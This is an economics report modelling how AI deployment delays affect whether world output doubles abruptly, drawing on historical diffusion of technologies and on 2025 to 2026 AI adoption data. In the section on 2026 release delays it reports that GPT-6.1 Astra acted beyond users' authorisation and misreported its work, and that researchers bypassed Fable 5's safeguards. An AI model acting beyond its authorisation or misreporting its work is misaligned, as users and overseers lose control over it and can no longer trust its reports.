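| Years for AI to take over all tasks | Tasks remaining when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in output over the four years before | Doubling test |
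|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 1.5-fold | Fails |
| 4 | 50% | 2-fold | Just passes |
| 5 | 40% | 2.5-fold | Passes |
| 10 | 20% | 3-fold | Passes |
| 40 | 5% | 3-fold | Passes |

These are years of actual use, so they include any change in the deployment delay. If AI's abilities expanded from no tasks to all of them in three years and every task took equally long to deploy, the economy would miss the four-year threshold. If the last tasks took a year longer to deploy than the first, it would just meet it. With unlimited AI for the automated tasks, as in Davidson's upper formula, the threshold rises to about six years.

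The speed of automation matters less if equipment limits growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarises a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines gradually replace scarce labour. If AI reaches full automation within 20 years, growth rises to about 18% a year. If it takes five years, growth rises to about 19%, which doubles output every four years. Automating four times as fast therefore adds only about one percentage point to growth, and both rates are far below the 100% needed to double output in a year.

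Other projections assume that deployment has already succeeded. RAND, a research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace them completely. Yearly growth was higher in the second world by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. RAND assumed that the advanced systems were safe and successfully deployed, so it estimated their possible effect on growth once in use but not how long deployment would take.

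### Bottlenecks that look like delays

Suppose every insurer has software that assesses a claim in seconds, but somebody still has to visit each damaged house, and there are too few inspectors. Claims would take nearly as long to settle as before. An economist looking only at the number of claims settled might conclude that insurers were slow to adopt AI, but settling claims faster would require training more inspectors rather than installing more software.

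The same confusion can arise for a whole economy. The table compares two economies, using the formula for the case where AI matches what people did and those people move to the remaining tasks.

| | Economy with a delay | Economy with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can do | 90% | 50% |
| Tasks that people use AI for | 50% | 50% |
| Output now, compared with no AI | 2-fold | 2-fold |
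| Output once people use AI for everything it can do | 10-fold | 2-fold |

Both economies produce the same output today. Faster adoption would raise output fivefold in the first and leave it unchanged in the second, where people already use AI for everything it can do.

The size of the remaining bottleneck depends on how easily the economy can make do with less of the tasks that AI cannot do. Erdil and Besiroglu use a formula in which people do a fraction $f$ of tasks and there is unlimited AI for the rest. If workers move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

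$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}.$$

If workers stay where they are, output rises by a factor of only $f^{1/\rho}$. With a tenth of tasks left to people and $\rho$ equal to −1, output rises 100-fold if workers move and tenfold if they do not. Under assumptions that Erdil and Besiroglu call pessimistic, with a quarter of tasks left and $\rho$ equal to −2, it rises eightfold if workers move and twofold if they do not.

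They base their range for $\rho$, from −1.2 to −0.14, on studies of how easily equipment replaces labour in the United States. Those studies do not measure how easily one task replaces another, so the true bottleneck could be stronger or weaker.

Delays in retraining workers can make a bottleneck worse. When $\rho$ is −1, output doubles once AI does about 29% of tasks if workers move to the remaining tasks immediately, but only at 50% if they never move. The GATE model lets users choose either extreme. *GATE* reports that the choice usually has only a modest effect on the path of growth, perhaps because AI eventually does every task in the model and human workers then matter little.

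A shortage of computing power can also look like slow adoption. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million AIs equivalent to human workers. More than three billion people had jobs that year, so AGI could have added only about 3% to the workforce if it had appeared then, however eager firms were to use it.

Comparing firms can help distinguish a delay from a bottleneck. If slow adoption is the problem, insurers that use AI throughout their business should outperform those that don't, and the others should gain by copying them. If inspectors are the bottleneck, even the most advanced insurers will gain little, and inspectors' pay will rise. Laws can cause either. A rule that courts may use AI only under human supervision makes the supervisors a bottleneck while it lasts, but it amounts to a delay if the government later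 repeals it.

Official statistics could also miss some growth because they are slow to count new products. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that this could hide explosive growth. They cited an estimate that counting free online content would have raised measured US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014.

A jump in growth when AGI arrives would not be enough to show that AGI had spread faster than earlier systems. AGI would do the cognitive tasks that those systems could not, so it would remove bottlenecks as it came into use, even if it took just as long to spread. In the bottleneck economy above, AI that could suddenly do 90% of tasks would raise output fivefold after the usual delay.

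## Historical data: how fast earlier technologies spread and reached output

Most growth models leave out the adoption delay or assume its length. Economic historians have estimated it for many earlier technologies, so we can check whether delays have fallen before, and by how much. The historical record also shows how long a technology can be in use before output rises noticeably.

### When technologies reached each country

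*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over the last two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Nobody recorded most of these adoption dates, so Comin and Hobijn inferred them from how the use of each technology grew. In their model, use grows quickly just after a technology arrives, because each improved version adds a lot when there are few others. Growth then slows towards a steady trend. Once they have allowed for national income and that trend, the logarithm of use rises in proportion to

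$$\ln(t - T),$$

where $t$ is the current year and $T$ is the year the technology arrived. This term adds four times as much to yearly growth five years after arrival as it does twenty years after. If growth is still slowing sharply, the technology probably arrived recently.

Comin and Hobijn (2008), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates the method with steam and motor ships, which it dates from an American patent of 1788. It estimates that they reached the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. But in almost a third of the 1,278 cases, the method implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped these cases and some imprecise estimates, which left about two thirds. In this version, the average lag was 47 years and the median 35, so some very slow cases pull up the average.

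In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 42 years. The table gives their estimates for six of the technologies. The last column leaves out the fastest and slowest tenths of countries.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag | Range of lags across countries |
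|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 58 to 171 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 4 to 92 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 16 to 71 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 6 to 65 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 11 to 17 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 3 to 9 years |

These lags start and end at different points from the deployment delay. They start at invention, when a technology may still work too poorly or cost too much to be useful, and they end when it arrives in a country, which can be long before most people there use it.

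The averages also count every country equally, whereas the doubling test depends on world output. Suppose three countries produce 60%, 30% and 10% of the world's output and adopt a technology after 10, 30 and 80 years. The average lag is 40 years, but the average weighted by output is 23. How fast AI spreads within the largest economies will therefore matter more to the test than when it reaches the average country.

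Comin and Mestieri also estimated how intensively each country used a technology once it had arrived, after adjusting for income. Countries outside the West used technologies about 47% as intensively as Western countries. For newer technologies, the two groups' adoption lags were more similar, but the gap in intensity was wider. Average income in the West rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and they calculate that differences in the spread of technology can account for about three quarters of that increase. In the twentieth century, how much countries used technologies mattered more than when they got them. AI could similarly be on sale in every country within months and still add little to world output for years.

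Inventions that failed are missing from these data. Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with records from both rich and poor countries, so each one had already spread widely. Some pre-AGI systems may never spread, because something better replaces them first. A historical average of successful technologies would understate the typical delay for such systems.

### How quickly the lags fell

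Countries have adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention. In the 2008 version of their paper, Comin and Hobijn found that when one technology was invented ten years after another, the delay between its invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter on average. The trend was nearly the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology.

This means the lag falls by 0.43 years for each year later a technology was invented. In Christiano's two-part economy, with potential AI output growing 2.5-fold a year, world output fails the doubling test if the lag falls by at least about 0.16 years per year of progress. If AI's deployment delay continued the historical trend linearly, world output would easily fail the test.

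But Comin and Hobijn point out that the trend cannot continue in a straight line. The internet took only six years to reach the average country, so another ten years of the trend would nearly eliminate the lag. Comin and Mestieri instead measured the decline as a percentage, and found that lags were about 1.1% shorter for each year later that a technology was invented. The same percentage removes less time from a short lag than from a long one.

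| Current delay | Fall per year of progress at the historical rate |
|---|---|
| 40 years | 0.42 years |
| 15 years | 0.16 years |
| 6 years | 0.06 years |
| 2 years | 0.02 years |

If pre-AGI systems take six years to spread, the historical rate would shorten the delay by about three weeks for each year of progress. This would change the result of the test only very close to the boundary. For the delay to fall much faster, there would have to be a cause specific to AI, such as AI doing its own integration work.

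Part of the historical decline also came from changes in the adopting countries. In an earlier study, Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted technologies faster if they had more education, were more open to trade and had already adopted the preceding technologies. They attributed faster diffusion since the Second World War to countries becoming more alike in these respects. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries caught up with one another three times as fast on technologies developed since 1925 as on earlier ones.

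If AGI arrived five years after a pre-AGI system, its potential buyers would be almost the same, with similar levels of schooling and trade. Gradual improvements in these levels can explain why the internet spread faster than the telephone, but they give little reason to expect AGI to spread much faster than the systems just before it.

The lags have also become more similar across countries. Excluding the fastest and slowest tenths of countries, the spread of spindles from the first country to the last took 113 years, and that of personal computers took six. When a technology reaches different countries decades apart, its effect on world output builds slowly, even if each country changes quickly. If AI reaches nearly every country at once, world output could rise more sharply, whether or not AGI spreads faster than earlier systems. However, the lags for the newest technologies may look more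 similar than they were, because records that end too soon leave out the slowest countries.

### Electric motors in American factories

Cross-country lags measure the time until a technology arrives, but not the time it then takes to raise output. The electric motor shows how long that second step can take, even in a leading economy. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the motor's first use in manufacturing to about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. The table shows the share of power driving machines in American factories that came from electric motors.

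| Year | Electric motors' share |
|---|---|
| 1889 | About 0.3% |
| 1899 | Under 5% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

The first figure follows from Devine's horsepower totals. The second comes from David (1990), and the last two come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

David suggested that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Few factories used electric motors then, which explains the lack of effect. It is harder to explain why productivity growth hardly sped up over the next two decades, when motors went from under 5% of factory power to more than half. David and Wright calculate that manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Devine's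 figures show a similar acceleration in output per hour, which rose 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and 72% in the ten years after.

The reason lies in how manufacturers first used the motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long steel shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to each machine. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running. If a shaft broke, all the machines in a room stopped. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even when a different layout would have suited the work better.

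Manufacturers at first replaced the steam engine with electric motors and kept everything else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they had replaced, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and short shaft. Finally, each machine got its own motor, and factories could remove the shafts.

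David and Wright explain that this last step brought the largest gains because it removed the heavy overhead shafts. Factories could then be lighter, single-floor buildings, and managers could place machines in the order in which materials moved through them. A change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. But a manufacturer usually needed a new factory to get these gains, and replacing the old one was often unprofitable while it still worked.

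The electric motor that replaced a steam engine was a drop-in replacement, like the drop-in worker Aschenbrenner imagines. It needed little integration work, which is also why it changed so little. An AI that takes over a claims handler's job and follows the same procedures might likewise leave most of the possible gains unrealized until insurers redesign how they handle claims.

Two differences between AI and electric motors suggest that the delay could be shorter for AI. A new motor saved a factory some of its power costs, whereas a drop-in AI worker saves a wage, and wages are a much larger part of most firms' costs. An AGI could also plan the reorganisation and manage much of it, which might shorten the part of the delay that lasted longest for electricity. The reorganisation would still have to wait for new buildings where the gains depended on them, and for managers to give up equipment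 that worked.

Electrification also shows that output growth can speed up abruptly after a technology has been improving for decades. Productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries between the 1910s and the 1920s, so a few exceptional firms cannot explain the surge. Many factories had been waiting for similar conditions. Electricity from central power stations became much cheaper after about 1914 to 1917, and the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plant. The end of mass immigration from Europe also pushed up wages. Relative to other prices, hourly industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. David and Wright think electrification and this change in the labour market together produced the surge.

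Even so, productivity in the private economy as a whole rose by only 22% over the decade, compared with 76% in manufacturing. The 22% rise works out to about 2% a year, far below the 19% a year needed for a four-year doubling. Electrification is therefore a precedent for abrupt change in one sector, but not for a sudden doubling of the whole economy.

### Computers and work that statistics miss

David drew the parallel with computers because economists in the 1980s were asking why the spread of computers had raised productivity so little. Output per hour in American private business grew by about 1.5% a year from 1990 to 1995, and by about 2.5% a year from 1995 to 1998. If computers caused most of that acceleration, the effect came more than twenty years after the personal computer, which Comin and Mestieri date to 1973. In 1999, David and Wright saw signs that a longer period of faster growth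 might follow, as it had with electricity.

Some of the apparent delay comes from how statisticians measure output. Suppose an insurer with 100 employees settles 100,000 claims a year. For two years, ten employees redesign procedures for a new computer system instead of settling claims, so the insurer settles 90,000 a year. Its measured productivity falls by 10% because the redesign work, though valuable, isn't counted as output. When the system is ready, the ten employees return to claims and the insurer settles 130,000 a year. Measured productivity then rises by 44%, although the real improvement over the old system is 30%.

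Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph, a dip followed by a steeper rise. It arises because national accounts treat a new computer as investment but usually omit the procedures and skills that a firm's own staff build up around it. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms do this work and looks unusually high once they begin to benefit from it.

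The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that output, properly counted, doubles over four years while the share of all work that goes into integrating AI rises from zero to 10%. Measured output, which leaves out the integration work, would grow to only 1.8 times its starting level. If everyone returned to ordinary work the following year, that alone would add 11% to measured output, so true growth of 80% that year would appear as a doubling. The official figures would show a one-year doubling without a four-year doubling before it, even though true output had doubled over the four years and did not double in the fifth.

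This matters only near the boundary, though. Integration would have to take up nearly half of all work to hide most of a doubling. AI might also reduce the problem, since firms would need fewer people for integration if AI did most of it.

### Slow technologies and weak early versions

A technology can spread slowly because early versions are not yet worth buying. Suppose a tractor costs a farmer $600 a year more than horses and saves 1,000 hours of labour. It pays only if an hour of labour costs more than 60 cents. A better tractor that saves 2,000 hours for the same extra $600 pays at anything above 30 cents. If labour costs less than 60 cents an hour, it is reasonable for a farmer to wait for the better machine or for wages to rise, even if nothing prevents him from buying the first one. Patel makes the same argument about AI, attributing its limited use to missing abilities.

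Tractors spread slowly by the usual estimates. Comin and Mestieri, who date them from 1892, found an average lag of 57 years. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo updated the estimates for the World Intellectual Property Organization in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* and found an average lag of 65 years for tractors and 41 years across all 31 technologies in the paper.

The tractor estimates look unreliable, however. In Fink and colleagues' results, the median and 90th-percentile lags are both 69 years, which would put the arrival of tractors in a large share of countries in exactly 1961. Their median and 90th-percentile estimates for fertiliser also fall in 1961. Two farm technologies are unlikely to have reached so many countries in the same year. It is more likely that many of the records begin around then, and that the method treated the start of the records as the arrival of the technology.

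Electric cars have a similar problem. Fink and colleagues date them from a General Motors prototype of 1973 and find an average lag of 37 years, with hardly any difference between countries. Their data on electric cars start in 2010, 37 years after the prototype. The uniform lag could therefore come from the start date of the data, or from a common cause such as batteries that were too poor or expensive everywhere until about 2010.

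Solar power is better evidence because its records start in 1983, long before most of the estimated arrivals. The average lag is 56 years from the first silicon solar cell in 1954. For wind power, dated from a large Danish turbine of 1978, it is 23 years. Solar cells could generate electricity in the 1950s, but hardly any power company would pay the price, so much of the 56-year lag was the time the technology took to become good enough to buy.

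The history of electric motors lets us separate the two causes more carefully. Before 1885, motors usually had less than one horsepower and could drive very little. Better motors appeared in 1885, and manufacturers first used them where motors had a particular advantage. Printers, who valued clean and steady power, owned more than a quarter of factory motor capacity in 1889. In 1891, the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power. Steam was still cheaper for large amounts.

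Weak and expensive early motors therefore explain much of the slow start, but less of the delay that followed. By 1895, motors could drive more than a thousand looms, yet electricity did not supply half of factory power until about 1919, and productivity took even longer to surge. Some of those 24 years were spent making electricity cheaper, and many were spent waiting for old factories to wear out. Neither the technology's limits nor slow managers explain the whole delay.

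Comparing successive versions of the same technology is the closest historical parallel to comparing pre-AGI systems with AGI. Fink and colleagues estimated separate lags for three generations of mobile network (2G, 3G and 4G).

| Generation | Launch | Average lag | Implied average arrival | Data begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2G | 1991 | 8 years | 1999 | 2000 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 years | 2008 | 2007 |
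| 4G | 2009 | 2 years | 2011 | 2012 |

On these estimates, 4G launched eight years after 3G but reached the average country only three years after 3G did. Aschenbrenner and others expect a similar effect at AGI. Across the three generations, lags shortened by about 5.7% for each year later that a generation launched, roughly five times the rate for technologies in general. At that rate, a seven-year delay would shrink by 0.4 years for each year of progress, well over the 0.16 that is enough to fail the doubling test in the earlier example.

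The apparent fall in the lag may partly reflect how soon after each launch data collection began, because each estimated arrival is within a year of the start of the data. The averages also cover different sets of countries (23 for 2G, 43 for 3G and 32 for 4G). The figures count everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they have ever used it.

If the fall is real, its likely cause is that newer technologies build on older ones. A mobile operator that already has masts, customers and billing systems can upgrade to 4G much more easily than it could build its first network. Comin and Hobijn found that having already adopted the preceding technology was one of the main influences on the speed of adoption. A later version that spreads fast for this reason cannot easily overtake the earlier one, because it relies on the earlier one having already spread. For example, an insurer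 that has connected one AI model to its records can switch to a better model quickly, but only because it has already adopted the first.

A technology can overtake an earlier one if it does not depend on the same groundwork. Mobile phones overtook landlines in many poorer countries because they needed no wire to each house. Landlines took about 50 years to reach the average country, while mobile phones took 14. Developing economies used landlines only 28% as intensively as advanced ones, and Fink and colleagues describe developing countries as having skipped the landline stage. To overtake pre-AGI systems in the same way, AGI would have to work in firms that had done little or none of the integration work for earlier AI.

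### The record of world growth

None of these technologies produced a jump in world output large enough to fail the doubling test. The table shows the doubling times since 1500 from Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, with his ratios between them. A higher ratio means growth sped up more sharply.

| Period | Doubling time | Ratio to the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1500 to 1820 | 223 years | 2.4 |
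| 1820 to 1870 | 83 years | 2.7 |
| 1870 to 1913 | 33 years | 2.5 |
| 1913 to 1940 | 31 years | 1.1 |
| 1940 to 1962 | 26 years | 1.2 |
| 1962 to 1977 | 15 years | 1.7 |
| 1977 to 2000 | 23 years | 0.7 |
| 2000 to 2019 | 19 years | 1.2 |

The highest ratio in his table, which goes back to 5000 BC, is 2.7, for the decades when industry spread beyond Britain. Christiano's test corresponds to a ratio of four. The ratio for 1913 to 1940, which includes the surge in American factories, was 1.1, though two world wars and a depression also affected those years. Growth slowed from 1977 to 2000, so the ratio fell below one.

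The ratios depend on where one period ends and the next begins. The half-century from 1820 to 1870 kept the change gradual. Leaving it out and comparing the period before 1820 directly with the one after 1870 would give a ratio of almost seven.

Kokotajlo's search doesn't require choosing periods. In AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), he used estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which came from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. He found only two such precedents, both before 3000 BC.

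For the older exception, he estimated how fast output grew before farming. It had risen by about $0.6 billion in 15,000 years and needed to rise by $1.8 billion to double, which would have taken 45,000 years at that pace. That is far longer than the 24,000 years that would have made the later growth count as gradual. But these figures are guesses about societies that left no records, and a modest error in the starting level could change the result.

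The 300 years after 1300 were also nearly an exception. World output doubled in that period but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before it, partly because output shrank between 1100 and 1300. It is not an exception because output had doubled over the 1,200 years ending in 1200. A decline followed by a recovery can therefore look like an abrupt takeoff, and a severe war or pandemic shortly before AGI could have the same effect.

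AI Impacts noted in May 2020 that the spreadsheet behind the search was "temporarily wrong", and the note remained after the page's last update that September. Even so, the absence of later exceptions is consistent with Davidson's table, which uses different estimates.

The record gives some support to Christiano's expectation that a slower doubling comes first, but it contains only a few large changes in the growth rate. During each of the recent changes, many technologies spread at different speeds through different countries and industries. Their effects overlapped, which smoothed growth even where a single industry changed abruptly. AGI could affect most kinds of work at once, so its effects would be smoothed less. But a technology can reach many countries at nearly the same time without speeding up growth. Between about 1984 and 1990, personal computers arrived in most of the countries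 that Comin and Mestieri studied, in the middle of the period when world growth slowed.

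## Observed use of current AI: release, adoption and measured output

Comin and Mestieri had to estimate when most technologies reached each country. AI developers announce their release dates, and the US Census Bureau has asked firms about their use of AI since 2023. These records show the release delay fairly clearly, but they are less informative about the adoption delay because most of them count AI users rather than measure how much work AI does.

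### Release delays in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each temporarily withheld a strong system from ordinary customers. In the table, a system counts as available once ordinary paying customers can use it.

| System | First known to exist | Available to ordinary paying customers | Main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February, in use at Anthropic | Never; the comparable Claude Fable 5 on 9 June | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
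| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | From 4 September | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September | Never; GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | Acting beyond its instructions and misreporting its work |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | Mid-October | Safety concerns and further testing |

Mythos Preview is the only one of the four models with a published date of first internal use. Anthropic gave its staff an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage internal systems. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on 7 April, with access limited to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and a general release would have helped attackers find them too. Anthropic's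 formal safety policy did not require this restriction.

Other customers got a comparable model on 9 June, 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos but has safeguards that pass requests on some topics to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Three days later, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases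 but also stops harmless programming requests more often.

OpenAI's Astra followed a similar course. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI named Astra as an upcoming model on 7 August, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. Selected organisations got the model on 3 September. Hall (2026), in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, reported that business customers and subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month got it a day later.

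OpenAI released Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions more slowly. It first offered them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems. On 5 November it launched a version of Astra for research on software flaws (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). Anthropic opened an expanded programme for vetted security professionals on 6 October, six months after it announced Mythos Preview.

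Google announced Argon on 30 September but restricted access over safety concerns (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It vetted organisations and limited access to approved teams (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*). Two weeks later, Google opened the model to paying developers, businesses and subscribers worldwide (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*).

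### Whether more capable systems wait longer

If release delays lengthen as AI improves, that is evidence against the claim that AGI will spread much faster than earlier systems. Delays did not lengthen steadily in 2026. Customers waited nine weeks from the announcement of Mythos Preview for a comparable model, four weeks from the first announcement about Astra, and two weeks for Argon. Models far weaker than Astra also had long delays. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months, and it released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model.

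The shorter waits may partly reflect when companies chose to announce. Google could have been using Argon for months before September. But developers can also reuse safeguards, much as a firm can reuse integration work. OpenAI built Astra's protections on those it had developed for its previous model, GPT-5.6. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5. It should not have to start again for each successor.

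A comparison of release dates also leaves out unreleased systems. Suppose three models reach customers after two, four and nine weeks, while a fourth is still in the laboratory after a year. The three released models waited five weeks on average, but the average for all four is already almost 17 weeks.

This omission could be serious if companies do not release their most capable systems. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that control over new models was falling behind their power. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that people at Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to keep future models inside the laboratories or stop training stronger ones. Neither company had announced such a policy for its whole next generation of models. Both reports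 rely on unnamed sources, although both companies confirmed that safety work had delayed some of their plans.

Whether a model can be released also depends on the kind of danger it poses. Fable 5 was dangerous mainly on certain subjects, so Anthropic could block those and sell the rest. GPT-6.1 Astra had faults that could affect any task, so an insurer, for example, could not avoid them by keeping the model away from cybersecurity. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

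OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new version. Faults of this kind might delay an AGI's release much longer, because people would want to give it larger tasks with less supervision.

Differences of a few weeks can affect the result of the doubling test only in close cases. In the earlier calculation, where AI's potential output grew 2.5-fold a year, the economy failed the test if the deployment delay fell by about two months for each year of progress. A release delay that lengthened by two months a year would cancel a fall of that size in the adoption delay, but it would offset little of a fall of several years.

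### Delays to training

Delaying training has a different effect from delaying release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported in late November that Anthropic would use the six weeks to develop new protections and might wait longer if they were not good enough by January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic moved the early training of its next model from November to January and separately paused the general release of new advanced models.

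Moving the training postpones the next model but does not change how long that model will take to spread. It gives existing models six more weeks to affect output first. Pausing general release, by contrast, lengthens the deployment delay. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. That pause also postponed later systems. If developers often pause training shortly before AGI, a four-year doubling of the world economy becomes a little more likely to come before AGI.

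### Access after release

Most people may still be unable to use a model after it goes on sale. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* reports that Astra reached subscribers paying $20 a month within days, but only in ChatGPT's work and coding tools. OpenAI gave no date for when free users would get access. Free users never received the previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, and waited about a month for a lighter model from the same family.

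In early 2026, OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users and about 50 million paying subscribers. If the proportions were similar in September, more than nine in ten users could not use Astra in ChatGPT. For those who could, Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you* gives OpenAI's estimated limits of five to 45 messages every five hours on the $20 plan and up to 900 on the $200 plan. The range is wide because longer tasks use more of the allowance.

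Safeguards can also interrupt ordinary work. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. An insurer that left Astra to sort claims overnight could find in the morning that the model had stopped after an hour. These safeguards let a developer release a model sooner, but they may make firms slower to depend on it.

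### People who use AI and firms that use AI

ChatGPT spread faster than any of the technologies that Comin and Mestieri studied. By July 2025, less than three years after its launch, it had about 700 million weekly users, equivalent to about a tenth of the world's adults, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025). These users sent roughly 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. By then, nearly three quarters of the messages had nothing to do with work, which leaves about seven work messages per user per week. The study covered consumer accounts, not those that employers provide, so it understates use at work.

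Poorer countries got access to AI quickly but use it less than richer countries do. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimated the share of working-age people who used generative AI.

| Countries | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% |

Use grew by about 8% in both groups over the half-year, so the gap between them widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points. For ChatGPT alone, Chatterji and colleagues found the fastest growth in low- and middle-income countries. Use in a poorer country can grow quickly from a low level and still add fewer users per thousand people than in a rich one. Comin and Mestieri found a similarly widening gap in how much countries used earlier technologies.

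The Census Bureau's figures for American firms from before and after late 2025 can't be compared directly, because the bureau changed its question. It used to ask whether a business had used AI in producing goods or services, and the share answering yes rose from under 4% in September 2023 to about 10% two years later. In late 2025 the bureau began to ask about AI in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping, and the share rose to between 17% and 18%. Most of that jump came from the change in wording.

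The survey also counts every business equally, so a small bakery has the same weight as a large bank. If the largest tenth of firms produce most of the output, total use of AI could rise a lot while the share of firms using it hardly changes.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys managers and gets much higher figures. In *The State of AI in 2025*, 88% of 1,993 respondents in 105 countries said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Only 23% said it was expanding the use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, beyond trials in some part of the business. About 39% reported any effect on operating profit, and most of those put it at less than 5%. Managers who answer a survey on AI may work for firms that are unusually keen on it, so the differences between these percentages are more informative than the percentages themselves.

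### Why different measures of use diverge

Trying a chatbot takes a few minutes and often requires no permission. Using it every day requires a frequent task that it does well enough. Rebuilding a department around it takes far longer because of the integration work.

Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers. After a year, 80 have tried AI and 30 use it every day, which saves those 30 a tenth of their time. Someone surveying the department could correctly report that 80% have used AI, 30% use it daily, or it saves 3% of the department's working hours. The insurer may still employ 100 handlers and settle the same number of claims.

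The measures also change at different speeds. The share of people who have ever tried AI can only rise, and it levels off once nearly everyone has. The number of hours AI saves can keep growing for decades after that, as people give it larger tasks. Similarly, the electric motor's share of factory power rose long before factories got most of the benefit.

The delay in adopting chatbots is therefore short if adoption means trying one but much longer if it means reorganising work, and only the longer delay matters much for when world output doubles.

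### From faster tasks to higher output

Results from trials of AI among programmers have varied widely with the workers and the tools. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The companies gave randomly chosen developers an AI tool that suggests code. Those who used the tool completed about 26% more tasks, though the estimate was imprecise. The tasks were mostly changes submitted to shared code, and a company may need many such changes before it has a product to sell.

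*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the research organisation METR. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them could be wrong by a similar margin.

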